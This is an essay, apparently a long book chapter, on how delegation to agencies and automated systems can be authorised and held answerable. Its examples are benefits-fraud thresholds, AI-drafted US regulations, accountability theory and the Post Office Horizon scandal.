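In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions under which elected legislators may authorize an agency and then insulate it from day-to-day politics. Legislators should be able to state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it, and the public's preferences about the goal should be fairly settled. The policy should be one that politicians would have trouble sticking to if they ran it themselves, and there should be good reason to think that the agency's tools work. The agency should not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Legislators also have to set its powers and procedures, and say what happens in an emergency.

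Monetary policy is the standard example of elected politicians setting a goal and leaving others to decide how to meet it. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank's main task in monetary policy is to keep prices stable. The government defines this as a numerical target, for many years 2 per cent inflation, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates to achieve it. Ministers cannot order a rate cut ahead of an election. The Treasury may give the Bank directions in extreme economic circumstances, but it must do so openly.

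This gives a reason for treating the Fed differently, which history alone did not. It might also support the outcome in *Slaughter*, though not the reasoning. Congress told the FTC to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices, and reasonable people disagree about what is unfair. Under Tucker's conditions, a body with such a loose goal is a poor candidate for insulation. But Congress could remedy this with a clearer law, without giving the president the power to fire everyone.

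Central banks don't fit the conditions perfectly either. Congress asked the Fed for "stable prices" without giving a number, and the Fed itself announced in 2012 that this meant 2 per cent inflation. Interest rates also affect savers and borrowers in opposite ways, and large bond purchases after the 2008 financial crisis raised the wealth of people who already owned assets. Tucker's last condition is still workable if it applies only to choices an agency makes to help one group over another, not to side effects. The distinction is hard to draw in a crisis, when a central bank may have to decide which firms to rescue.

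Tucker adds that the law authorizing an agency must come from an elected legislature and also state a purpose that anybody could use to judge the agency. This requirement matters even more when software carries out the task, because somebody then has to turn the purpose into a number.

### An engineer's setting as a policy choice

Of the 1,000,000 claims that reach the invented benefits agency each year, 20,000 are wrong. Suppose its engineers are choosing between two thresholds for stopping payment:

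| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct claims stopped | 29,400 | 4,900 | 24,500 |
| All claims stopped | 45,400 | 16,900 | 28,500 |
| Wrong claims as a share of those stopped | 35% | 71% | |

If the agency chooses A over B, it catches 4,000 more wrong claims and stops payment to 24,500 more people who did nothing wrong, or about six for each extra wrong claim it catches.

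Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a delay does. If each wrong claim would cost the public £1,000, then, leaving aside the cost of the extra reviews, A is better only if stopping a correct claim does less than about £163 of harm (£1,000 divided by 6.125). A short delay might do less harm than that to a claimant with savings, but it could do far more to someone who misses the rent. Engineering skill can't settle how to weigh these people against taxpayers, so setting the threshold is a policy choice even if it is made in a technical meeting.

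It is also the kind of choice about who gains and who loses that Tucker wanted elected officials to make. Yet a law requiring the agency to pay promptly and prevent fraud would permit either threshold. The agency could act within a valid grant of power and still leave the most important decision to an engineer who assumed that catching more fraud was the goal.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, distinguishes administrative mistakes, such as poor calibration, badly chosen data and careless monitoring, from political mistakes, which are failures to define and authorize the trade-offs between values. A bug that made the benefits model give high scores to everyone who had recently moved house would be an administrative mistake. If the model worked perfectly at threshold A but no elected official had considered the extra 24,500 people, the mistake would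 be political. The officials who review flagged claims cannot correct a political mistake, even if every review is entirely competent, because they see the claims one at a time and only after the delay has begun.

Santoro therefore wants political authorities to define what a system may optimise before anyone deploys it. But approving a number once would not be enough. Suppose fraud falls, and only 10,000 of the million claims are wrong. If the model stops the same proportions of wrong and correct claims as before, A now catches 8,000 wrong claims and stops 29,700 correct ones, while B catches 6,000 and stops 4,950. Compared with B, A now stops about twelve more correct claims for each extra wrong claim it catches. Neither the threshold nor the software has changed, but the agency is now following a policy twice as harsh as the one ministers approved.

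Legislators could instead authorize a trade-off between catching wrong claims and stopping correct ones. For example, they might let the agency stop at most three more correct claimants for each additional wrong claim it catches, and leave engineers to find a threshold that achieves this. This would resemble the Bank of England's inflation target. It would also require legislators to state publicly how many innocent claimants they are willing to inconvenience, which may be why laws seldom set such limits.

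The difficulty grows when a system chooses some of its own objectives. Santoro imagines a city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, electricity, policing and repairs, and later approves an update that lets it set intermediate goals. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. More patrols go where the police have recorded more incidents, and those patrols then record still more. The city authorized both the platform and the update, and the platform did what it was built to do, but no elected official decided which neighbourhoods should get better roads and which should get more police.

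### Rules that a model drafts

The threshold applies a policy to individual cases, but US agencies have also begun to use AI to write the policy. ProPublica's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) reported on plans at the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In December 2025 staff saw a demonstration of a version of Google's Gemini that could produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He said he wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. According to one staff member, the department had by then used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

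Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail. Courts can then throw out a rule that is arbitrary or badly explained. The department expected AI to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of drafting rules, and some staff feared that they would be left proofreading its output. Ascher thinks this comes close to letting the model make the agency's decisions rather than support them.

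Outsiders find it hard to tell how much agencies use AI in rulemaking. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases. Because AI-written text can pass unnoticed, people who might want to challenge its use in court do not know which rules to challenge. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that agencies would find it harder to explain and defend their decisions.

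Agencies may also use software to handle public input. In October the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, began a study of how agencies process comments on proposed rules. According to Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026), the study covers "algorithmic tools", though the notice does not mention AI by name.

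The Transportation Department's plan has no obvious flaw under the *Slaughter* account of control. The department's leaders serve at the president's pleasure, and Zerzan said that the president was very excited about the project. An unbroken chain of dependence connects the most junior lawyer to the White House. Yet the important choices in a pipeline rule might come from a model that nobody in the chain instructed in detail, and a tired official might approve the draft because it looked fine.

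The president remains to blame for the rule, whoever or whatever wrote it, as Roberts could argue, but the power to fire officials controls an agency only as far as those officials control its decisions. If the president replaces the general counsel, the successor can still ask Gemini for another draft. Easier drafting also makes Gorsuch's worry more serious. The labour of writing and justifying rules used to limit how much of Congress's delegated power an administration could use in four years, and that limit may be disappearing just as the president gains control of more agencies.

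### Decisions said to be non-delegable

One response is to reserve some decisions for people. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of public decisions. It argues that governing involves being accountable, so a human must remain answerable for decisions that exercise governing authority, however capable AI systems become. If people instead reserved only the tasks that machines do badly, the list would shrink as models improved.

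Engin and colleagues think that a state also fails the public when it declines to use an automated system that would clearly help people. If a model can find sick children whose parents have not claimed a benefit, insisting on a slower search by hand also does harm, because those children wait longer for help.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, which has long dealt with legislators and judges who know less than the agencies they supervise. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but the lessons apply more widely. When Congress delegates power to an agency, American law requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be especially explicit on questions of major importance. Agencies must listen to the public. They must also consider the evidence and give their real reasons, which allows a court to check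 how they reached a decision even when it cannot judge whether the decision was right.

Caputo derives a graded approach from this. An AI company might let a system work out when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, if people have given the system clear guidance and an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. Other matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may be so important that humans should design the rules themselves or at least closely direct the systems that do. Caputo also allows for a non-delegable area, but bases it on how much is at stake.

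Caputo presents the comparison with agencies as preliminary, and it has weaknesses. The intelligible principle has been a weak limit in practice. The Supreme Court struck down laws for breaking it in 1935 and has hardly done so since, and Gorsuch complained that agencies still work under instructions as open as "public convenience, interest, or necessity". A human agency can argue about what such a phrase means case by case, but an engineer configuring a model under a deadline will pick a number. A language model's reasons are also hard to check, since it can write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with how it produced the decision. Caputo hopes that research on the inner workings of models will eventually make their reasons easier to check than those of officials.

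A requirement that a human be answerable may instead be too easy to meet. The British officer responsible for the benefits computer meets it without reading any claims. A benefits agency with a million claims could automate very little if answering for a decision meant examining it, but could automate everything if it only meant being named as responsible for the system. The useful requirement is somewhere in between, and Caputo's rules help to locate it by separating the choice of policy from its application.

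At the benefits agency, only elected representatives would decide how many claimants may be delayed for each wrong payment prevented. The software could search for a threshold that meets this ratio, and a minister could approve the result. If fraud fell and the ratio moved outside the limits, the agency would have to change the threshold or ask Parliament for new limits. Officials would not need to review every claim before the model acted on it, but Parliament would have made the most important decision, and its instruction would be precise enough for others to notice if the engineers ignored it.

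## Answerability

The second criterion, answerability, requires an agency to account for its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. Without this account, parliament may never find out whether the agency followed even a precise instruction. Most of the literature calls this accountability, but politicians use that word for almost anything good. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey which found that the word appeared in the titles of 50 to 70 bills before the US Congress in every two-year term between 2001 and 2006, and that most of those bills hardly mentioned it again.

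### Bovens's definition

Mark Bovens, who also co-wrote the study of Dutch student grants, wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), lists seven elements:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation to the forum.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify something.
4. That something is the actor's own conduct.
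5. The forum can ask questions.
6. It can pass judgment.
7. The actor may face consequences.

The actor can be one official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist. First the actor tells the forum what it did, then the two debate whether that was right, and finally the forum judges the actor's conduct.

Several things people call accountability lack some of these elements. A benefits agency that publishes its error rates on a website is transparent, but nobody in particular has to read them, and the agency owes no reply to anyone who does. If it consults claimants before it chooses a threshold for stopping payments, they participate in the decision, but the agency has not yet done anything to answer for. If it relaxes the threshold because the public has turned against it, the agency is being responsive, but it can do that without explaining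 itself to anyone. Bovens keeps these concepts apart because each needs its own evidence and they have no common scale on which to combine them into a single score.

Control is broader than answerability. A minister can also control an agency through orders, budgets and laws, none of which require the agency to explain what it has done. In practice, the two can overlap. Some parliaments make ministers justify their position before a European meeting, and may force them to change it. Officials who expect awkward questions may also change a policy before anyone asks.

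### Whether a forum needs sanctions

Scholars disagree about the seventh element, the possibility of sanctions. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with Strøm and the political scientist Richard Mulgan, who hold that sanctions must be possible. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. The sanction need not follow, as long as the actor knows it could.

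A strict rule that accountability requires the power to impose sanctions would exclude ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against the government. In many countries they cannot punish anybody, yet they often get wrongs corrected. Bovens therefore writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions", and counts anything from a fine to the discomfort of explaining oneself on television. Consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office that finds waste can tell parliament, which puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency.

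This wording makes the seventh element fairly easy to satisfy, since almost any public criticism is unpleasant for someone. An agency head who is unmoved by bad press still meets the definition and may not change how they act.

The political scientist James Fearon defines accountability in terms of sanctions and does not require explanations. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), A is accountable to B if both understand that A should act on B's behalf, and B can reward or punish A for how it does so. Voters who remove a government after a recession satisfy this definition even if no minister ever explained a decision to them. Under Bovens's definition, the government would also have had to face questions. Those questions are useful mainly because they help the forum find out what happened, and punishing without finding out may do little good.

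### Three tests and a head office

An arrangement that has all seven elements may still work badly. Bovens offers three tests, based on different ideas about what answerability is for. The democratic test is whether the arrangement helps elected bodies find out what officials are doing and make them change it. The constitutional test is whether it prevents abuse of power, and the learning test is whether it gives an agency the feedback and motive to do its job better.

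A court that strikes down a law may pass the constitutional test but fail the democratic one, because it protects people from the state by overruling the legislature they elected. Bovens makes a similar point about the European Union's independent agencies. The Court of Justice, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office all oversee them, but the agencies' connection to any elected forum is very indirect.

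*Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) applied the tests to eight boards that oversee Dutch agencies working at arm's length from ministers. It drew on interviews with about 40 board members, agency staff and civil servants. On paper, such a board could pass every test, because the minister appoints its members, it has to approve major financial decisions, and its members are very experienced.

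In practice the boards passed only the learning test. They met the managers about every two months, heard about big decisions early enough to influence them, and asked difficult questions, but they made little attempt to uncover wrongdoing. They could demand access to an agency's buildings and administration, and some could question employees in private, but they rarely used these powers. In 2004 the press and then parliament attacked the social security agency UWV over the cost of its new head office, and its director had to leave. The board had approved general guidelines for the move but had not checked whether the managers followed them.

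The boards also did little for elected politicians. "I'm not here to help the minister," a board member told the researchers. When an agency quarrelled with its minister, the board tended to take the agency's side, and one board advised the managers to negotiate hard with the ministry over money.

The good result on learning is based mostly on what board members and managers said about each other, and people who enjoy a respectful conversation may overestimate what it achieves. The board's failure in the UWV affair is firmer evidence because it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the meetings. The tests may also conflict. Managers spoke freely to the boards partly because the boards were not trying to catch them out, and a board that searched their offices would probably hear less from them.

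### When good conduct pays

Suppose the benefits agency ought to test its model every year against a sample of claims that investigators have checked thoroughly. The test takes staff away from other work, and the results might be embarrassing. A parliamentary committee condemns an agency that skips the test with probability *d*, and wrongly condemns an agency that ran it with probability *f*. The agency's managers would pay *S* to avoid the sanction that follows condemnation, and *c* to avoid the test itself.

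If the managers skip the test, they can expect to lose *d* × *S*. If they run it, they lose *c* for certain and can expect to lose another *f* × *S* through mistaken blame. Good conduct therefore pays only if *c* + *f* × *S* is no greater than *d* × *S*, which is the same as

(*d* − *f*) × *S* ≥ *c*

Here are three committees, all with a sanction of 100 and a test that costs 20:

| Committee | Cost of running the test | Cost of skipping it | Cheaper choice |
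|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 60 | Run it |
| *d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 30 | Skip it |
| *d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.3 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 30 | Skip it |

One committee might have an audit office that can repeat the agency's test, while another might rely on newspapers. A careless agency is somewhat more likely to end up in the news, but whether an agency has a terrible case in a given year also depends on chance.

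Parliament could try to make up for the second committee's poor judgment with a harsher sanction. Once the sanction *S* reaches 200, managers who run the test expect to lose no more than those who skip it. But 40 of that expected loss comes from blame they do not deserve, and good people may not want the job under those conditions. No sanction will help the third committee, because it cannot tell managers who run the test from those who skip it. If *S* rises to 1,000, managers expect to lose 320 if they run the test and 300 if they skip it. Whatever the sanction, those who run the test are worse off by exactly its cost.

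The power to fire an agency's head, which the Supreme Court strengthened in *Slaughter*, increases *S* but does not change *d* or *f*. If a president cannot tell whether an agency is well run, the power to fire its head gives the president very little control over its quality, but quite a lot over its loyalty, which is easier to see.

The committee also has to work out whose conduct it is judging. Several officials handle a policy before it takes effect, and those who shaped it have often moved on by the time it fails. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Parliaments usually hold the minister responsible for everything, which at least gives them someone to question. But if they condemn a minister who could not have known about a skipped test as readily as one who ignored a warning, *d* and *f* are nearly equal for the minister. Judging each official on their own conduct would be fairer,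 but it takes far more evidence.

The inequality doesn't account for some managers who would run the test out of conscience, even if nobody was watching. A forum can be useful just by helping to find them.

### Voters as the forum

Voters usually know how things turned out but not what the government did to bring it about. Ferejohn (1986) models this situation in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Voters see only the result, which is the officeholder's effort multiplied by luck. The officeholder learns how good the luck is before deciding how hard to work. Voters re-elect anyone whose result reaches a threshold.

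Suppose an officeholder's result is effort multiplied by luck, luck is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and keeping office is worth 80 units of effort. If voters demand a result of 40, the officeholder makes just enough effort to reach it when luck is at least 0.5. When luck is worse, re-election would take more effort than it is worth, so the officeholder does nothing and loses. The average result is 20. If voters demand 70, the officeholder tries only in the luckiest eighth of cases, and the average falls to 8.75. If they demand 10, the officeholder tries in seven cases out of eight but produces only 10 each time, so the average is again 8.75.

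In hard times, voters in this model reject an officeholder who made a reasonable effort as surely as one who made none. In the inequality, *d* and *f* are both 1, so officeholders make no effort. Ferejohn also found that voters get more out of politicians when politicians value office more, and less when two parties take turns in power, because a party that expects to return soon has less to fear from losing.

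In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn concluded that voters should always keep the same threshold. Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected this result in a comment on the paper, showing that voters do better with thresholds that get easier over time, which draw more effort out of the politician early on. The basic problem remains that voters cannot separate effort from luck.

A further difficulty is that voters with different interests lose control of the officeholder if each of them looks only at their own benefits. The officeholder then needs to satisfy only a bare majority and can choose the people who ask for least. To be included, voters have to lower their demands, and in the model they end up demanding nothing. They regain control if they agree to judge the government by how the country as a whole is doing, but Ferejohn leaves open how they would agree on a measure.

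Every politician in Ferejohn's model has the same abilities and aims. Fearon pointed out that real voters also try to choose "good types", competent people who want what the voters want. This can conflict with punishing bad performance. If voters think an officeholder who had one bad term is still better than the challenger, they have no reason to carry out a threat to remove them, and the officeholder knows this.

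A forum can help select better agency heads even if it is too inaccurate to make them careful through the threat of punishment. Suppose half of all agency heads run the test out of conscience and the other half always skip it. The second committee, with *d* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2, could not make running the test worthwhile. But 60 per cent of the heads it condemns will be careless, so replacing them at random from the same pool produces a small improvement on average. The figure is about 86 per cent for the first committee. It is 50 per cent for the third, which condemns both kinds equally often, so replacing the heads it condemns produces no improvement on average.

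*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) examines how well American voters judge disaster policy by comparing federal disaster spending with county results in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief. It gained none for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

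A president could therefore save the country $15 million by spending $1 million on preparedness, and get no electoral benefit from it. The study is observational, so it cannot completely rule out other differences between the counties that received relief and those that did not. But the pattern is consistent with voters rewarding what they can see, since people notice a relief cheque but rarely notice that a flood was kept from their street. Voters can remove the government in either case, but they have almost no evidence for judging its work on preparedness.

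### When answering makes decisions worse

An official who wants to keep their job may do what looks right to the forum instead of what is right. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). In their model, an official makes a decision, and whoever is in office afterwards makes a second one. Each decision has two options, and the public thinks one is more likely to be right. The official knows which is better for the public, but may not share the public's aims. If there is an election between the two decisions, voters have to judge the official before they learn whether the first decision was right.

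Suppose the popular option is right 60 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of officials share the public's aims. The formulas in the paper then give these averages:

| Who decides | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An elected official who mainly wants to stay in office | 1.40 |
| An official who does not face re-election | 1.60 |
| An elected official who cares more about the decision | 1.63 |

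An official who mainly wants to stay in office picks the popular option before the election, whatever the facts, and is right 60 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the official has no election left to win, so the second decision is as good as an unelected official's. Officials who care more about the decision than about staying in office follow their own judgment both times. With these officials, the election helps slightly, because one who picked the unpopular option is less likely to share the public's aims, and voters can replace them.

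If voters are likely enough to learn before an election whether an official's decision was right, even an official who cares only about keeping office has reason to choose the right option. On technical questions, voters often will not learn this in time. An official who is going to follow public opinion anyway also has no reason to spend money on finding out the facts. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions belong with officials who do not face re-election, including appointed bureaucrats. This supports central bank independence without relying on the argument from credible commitment.

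Elected officials seem to behave differently from appointed ones. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and co-authors, who found that people file more employment discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election, and that households pay less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. It is harder to tell whether elected officials are pandering, because low electricity prices might mean either that regulators protect consumers or that they let companies put off repairs that nobody will notice until after the election.

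Experts can also try to look competent, which may do as much harm as trying to be popular. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguished between information about an expert's actions and information about their consequences. Suppose good bridge inspectors normally start with the oldest bridges, but one inspector has a private suspicion about a fairly new bridge. If superiors can see the schedule but can't tell which inspections prevented an accident, starting with the new bridge looks like incompetence, so the inspector may ignore the suspicion.

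This conformity hurts the superiors because the inspector makes a worse decision, and because good and bad inspectors now follow the same schedule, which makes them harder to tell apart. In Prat's argument, the harm comes from seeing actions, not results, so it is not a general case for secrecy. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat also found that the two kinds of information complement each other. Publishing an agency's internal deliberations is therefore probably most useful where outsiders can also find out how its decisions turned out.

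Adding forums can also make things worse. Bovens and colleagues describe an "accountability overload", in which officials face too many demands on their time, contradictory standards, or targets so unrealistic that officials are tempted to evade them. Some researchers warn of a trap in which agencies get better at satisfying their assessors without getting better at their work. An agency that learns to produce perfect paperwork for a badly run service lowers *d* in the inequality, and its assessors may not notice.

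### Police patrols and fire alarms

Few forums can look at everything an agency does. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to decide where to look. With police patrols, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, hoping to find or deter violations. With fire alarms, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions and complain about them, and legislators respond to the complaints.

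McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers "fire alarm" oversight, in which it responds to complaints about agencies, to "police patrols", in which it looks for problems itself. Patrols take up time on decisions nobody objects to and still miss many that cause complaints. With fire alarms, other people do most of the searching, and legislators get credit for helping those who complain. Scholars who saw few patrols had concluded that Congress neglected oversight, but McCubbins and Schwartz thought it had chosen a form that took less of its time.

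Later research suggests that Congress is also more active than its critics thought. In an exploratory analysis, *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) reports that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that oversight hearings substantially affect what agencies do. Hearings can be part of a patrol or a response to an alarm, so their effect does not show which of the two works better.

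Dutch ministries treated agency boards partly as fire alarms, which are useful only if somebody notices a problem and wants to report it. The ministries took any public criticism from a board very seriously because they assumed the agency would have done everything it could to prevent that criticism. But the board of UWV did not stop the spending on the head office, and the public row did not start with the board.

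At the benefits agency, alarms would detect wrongly stopped payments far better than wrongly approved ones. At the lower of its two error rates for sound claims, the model wrongly stops 4,900 payments, and those claimants will notice when the money does not arrive. It also lets 8,000 wrong claims through, but people who receive money they are not entitled to rarely write to their representative about it. A committee that relied on complaints would hear almost nothing about these claims and would need a patrol to find them. A random sample of 1,000 paid claims would contain about eight wrong ones, which auditors could count if they could recognise a wrong claim.

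## Answering for decisions made with automated systems

An agency that relies on software has to explain conduct it may not fully understand. Its managers may only be repeating what a contractor told them, and the body it answers to then has to decide whether to believe people who cannot check what they are saying. For well over a decade, the British Post Office wrongly told courts, ministers and Parliament that its accounting system was reliable.

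### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office is a company whose only shareholder is the government. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches, and from 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu built and maintained. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster. Its own investigators and lawyers also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people faced prosecution, only 50 or 60 of them escaped conviction, and some 236 went to prison.

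Fujitsu's engineers knew most about the faults in Horizon and kept a log of them, and some of this knowledge reached the Post Office. In 2010 staff from both companies discussed a fault that had upset the accounts of about sixty branches, and noted that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The people convicted in Post Office prosecutions did not see that advice until 2020.

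Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the first volume of his final report covers the harm to victims and their compensation, but also gives some early conclusions about who knew what. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports Williams's finding that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. Some employees also knew of defects in its replacement. The company still treated the data as always accurate.

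Ministers could have asked about this, since the government owned the company. In May 2010 Ed Davey, then postal services minister, declined to meet Alan Bates, the leader of the subpostmasters' campaign, because the government kept the Post Office at arm's length. He met Bates that October but relied on the Post Office for answers, and later accused it of lying to ministers. Members of Parliament could also ask, and in February 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, told a Commons committee that the company had no evidence of miscarriages of justice. Vennells has since told the inquiry that she was "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

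So the company under suspicion was also the main source of information for everyone who was supposed to question it. A forum that relies on such a source hears the same assurance whether or not the system works. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office did hire the forensic accountants Second Sight, whose 2013 interim report described faults in Horizon, but it sacked them in 2015. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* adds that the Post Office then spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in court that Horizon was to blame. The subpostmasters still won, and in December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls.

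Informing the forum was the first of the steps in Bovens's account to fail, and this made proper questioning and judgment very difficult. The inquiry has done much better, with 298 witnesses and nearly 2.3 million pages of documents, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. But Williams could not compel the Post Office's former general counsel, who lives in Australia, to give oral evidence.

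Consequences have also come slowly. Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives did not expect to have their files ready for prosecutors until late 2027 or early 2028. The volume on blame was still unpublished then. Meanwhile, victims had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

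Horizon's makers had written down many of its faults in plain English, and nothing about the system was too complex for people to understand. Its opacity was, in Burrell's terms, intentional. A forum with the right to see the error log, and a reason to ask for it, could have removed much of that opacity.

### The presumption that computers work

The criminal courts had that right, but they were judging the subpostmasters, not the Post Office, and the law gave them little reason to use it. The Post Office relied on a presumption that its computers were working, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains.

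The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says that English courts assume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that if a defendant can show the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove it was working. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended doing so in 1997.

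Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, points out that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if what it presumes is unrealistic or if it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that rebutting the presumption that a computer was working correctly usually takes evidence from inside the system; but a subpostmaster had access only to a terminal in a shop.

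The presumption can also mislead when the system is very good. Suppose a system like Horizon wrongly reports a large shortfall in only one of every 10,000 weekly branch accounts. With 14,000 branches there are 728,000 accounts a year, so about 73 innocent people a year will seem to have lost or stolen money. There were roughly 60 actual prosecutions a year. A court would be correct to think that the computer gets 99.99 per cent of accounts right, but the court sees only accounts with a reported shortfall, and the share of those reports that are false depends on how many subpostmasters steal.

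In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), republished by Parallel Parliament, records the argument that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal and in March offered a milder one, which would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, because the minister, Baroness Levitt, seemed ready to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

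Ministers from both main parties have defended the presumption because almost every criminal case now includes some computer evidence, and they fear long delays if prosecutors have to prove every time that the machines worked. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so pervasive can hardly stay above the law (Parallel Parliament). Lord Arbuthnot noted in March that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament). The risk of delay is a reasonable objection to requiring proof in every case, but a much weaker one to making prosecutors hand over fault records when a defendant disputes the figures.

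The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 1 May record the same worry about "potentially severe consequences". The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken, but the changes concern hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, a narrower matter than the presumption itself. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore remains in place, although it helped to cause a scandal that has cost well over a billion pounds.

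The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a tougher approach for American courts, which would require some machine output to meet the standards for human expert witnesses, including reliable methods. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the proposal further, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

Software may soon also influence which evidence the defence gets to see. British prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence, and the Post Office failed badly at this. The government announced in the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* that police will use AI to review and summarise evidence, since an average fraud case now involves more than 4 million documents. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that prosecutors will be relying on design choices made by people outside the case, in tools that prosecutors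 do not control and may not fully understand. If a defendant asks why nobody disclosed an email, the officer may only be able to say that the software ranked it as irrelevant. The government says officers will still exercise professional judgment, so much depends on what a human reviewer can actually do.

### Eleven minutes a claim

The benefits agency's model flags 45,400 claims a year at threshold A, the harsher of its two settings. If five officials each work 1,600 hours a year reviewing them, they have under 11 minutes per claim, compared with about 28 at threshold B. If a proper check, including a call to the claimant's employer or landlord, takes 40 minutes, the agency would need about 19 reviewers at A and about seven at B.

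In 11 minutes an official can read a file and notice anything odd, but probably can't establish whether the claim is sound. The official's name still goes on the decision. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives that name to people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The subpostmasters who used Horizon were in this position. They had to declare that their accounts balanced before they could start a new trading period, so in a sense they were the system's human reviewers. Some who signed off figures they could not explain were later charged with false accounting, and some subpostmasters went to prison.

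### Experiments on reviewers

Many people worry that officials defer to computers more than they would to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. Participants decided on teachers' contracts at an imaginary school. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

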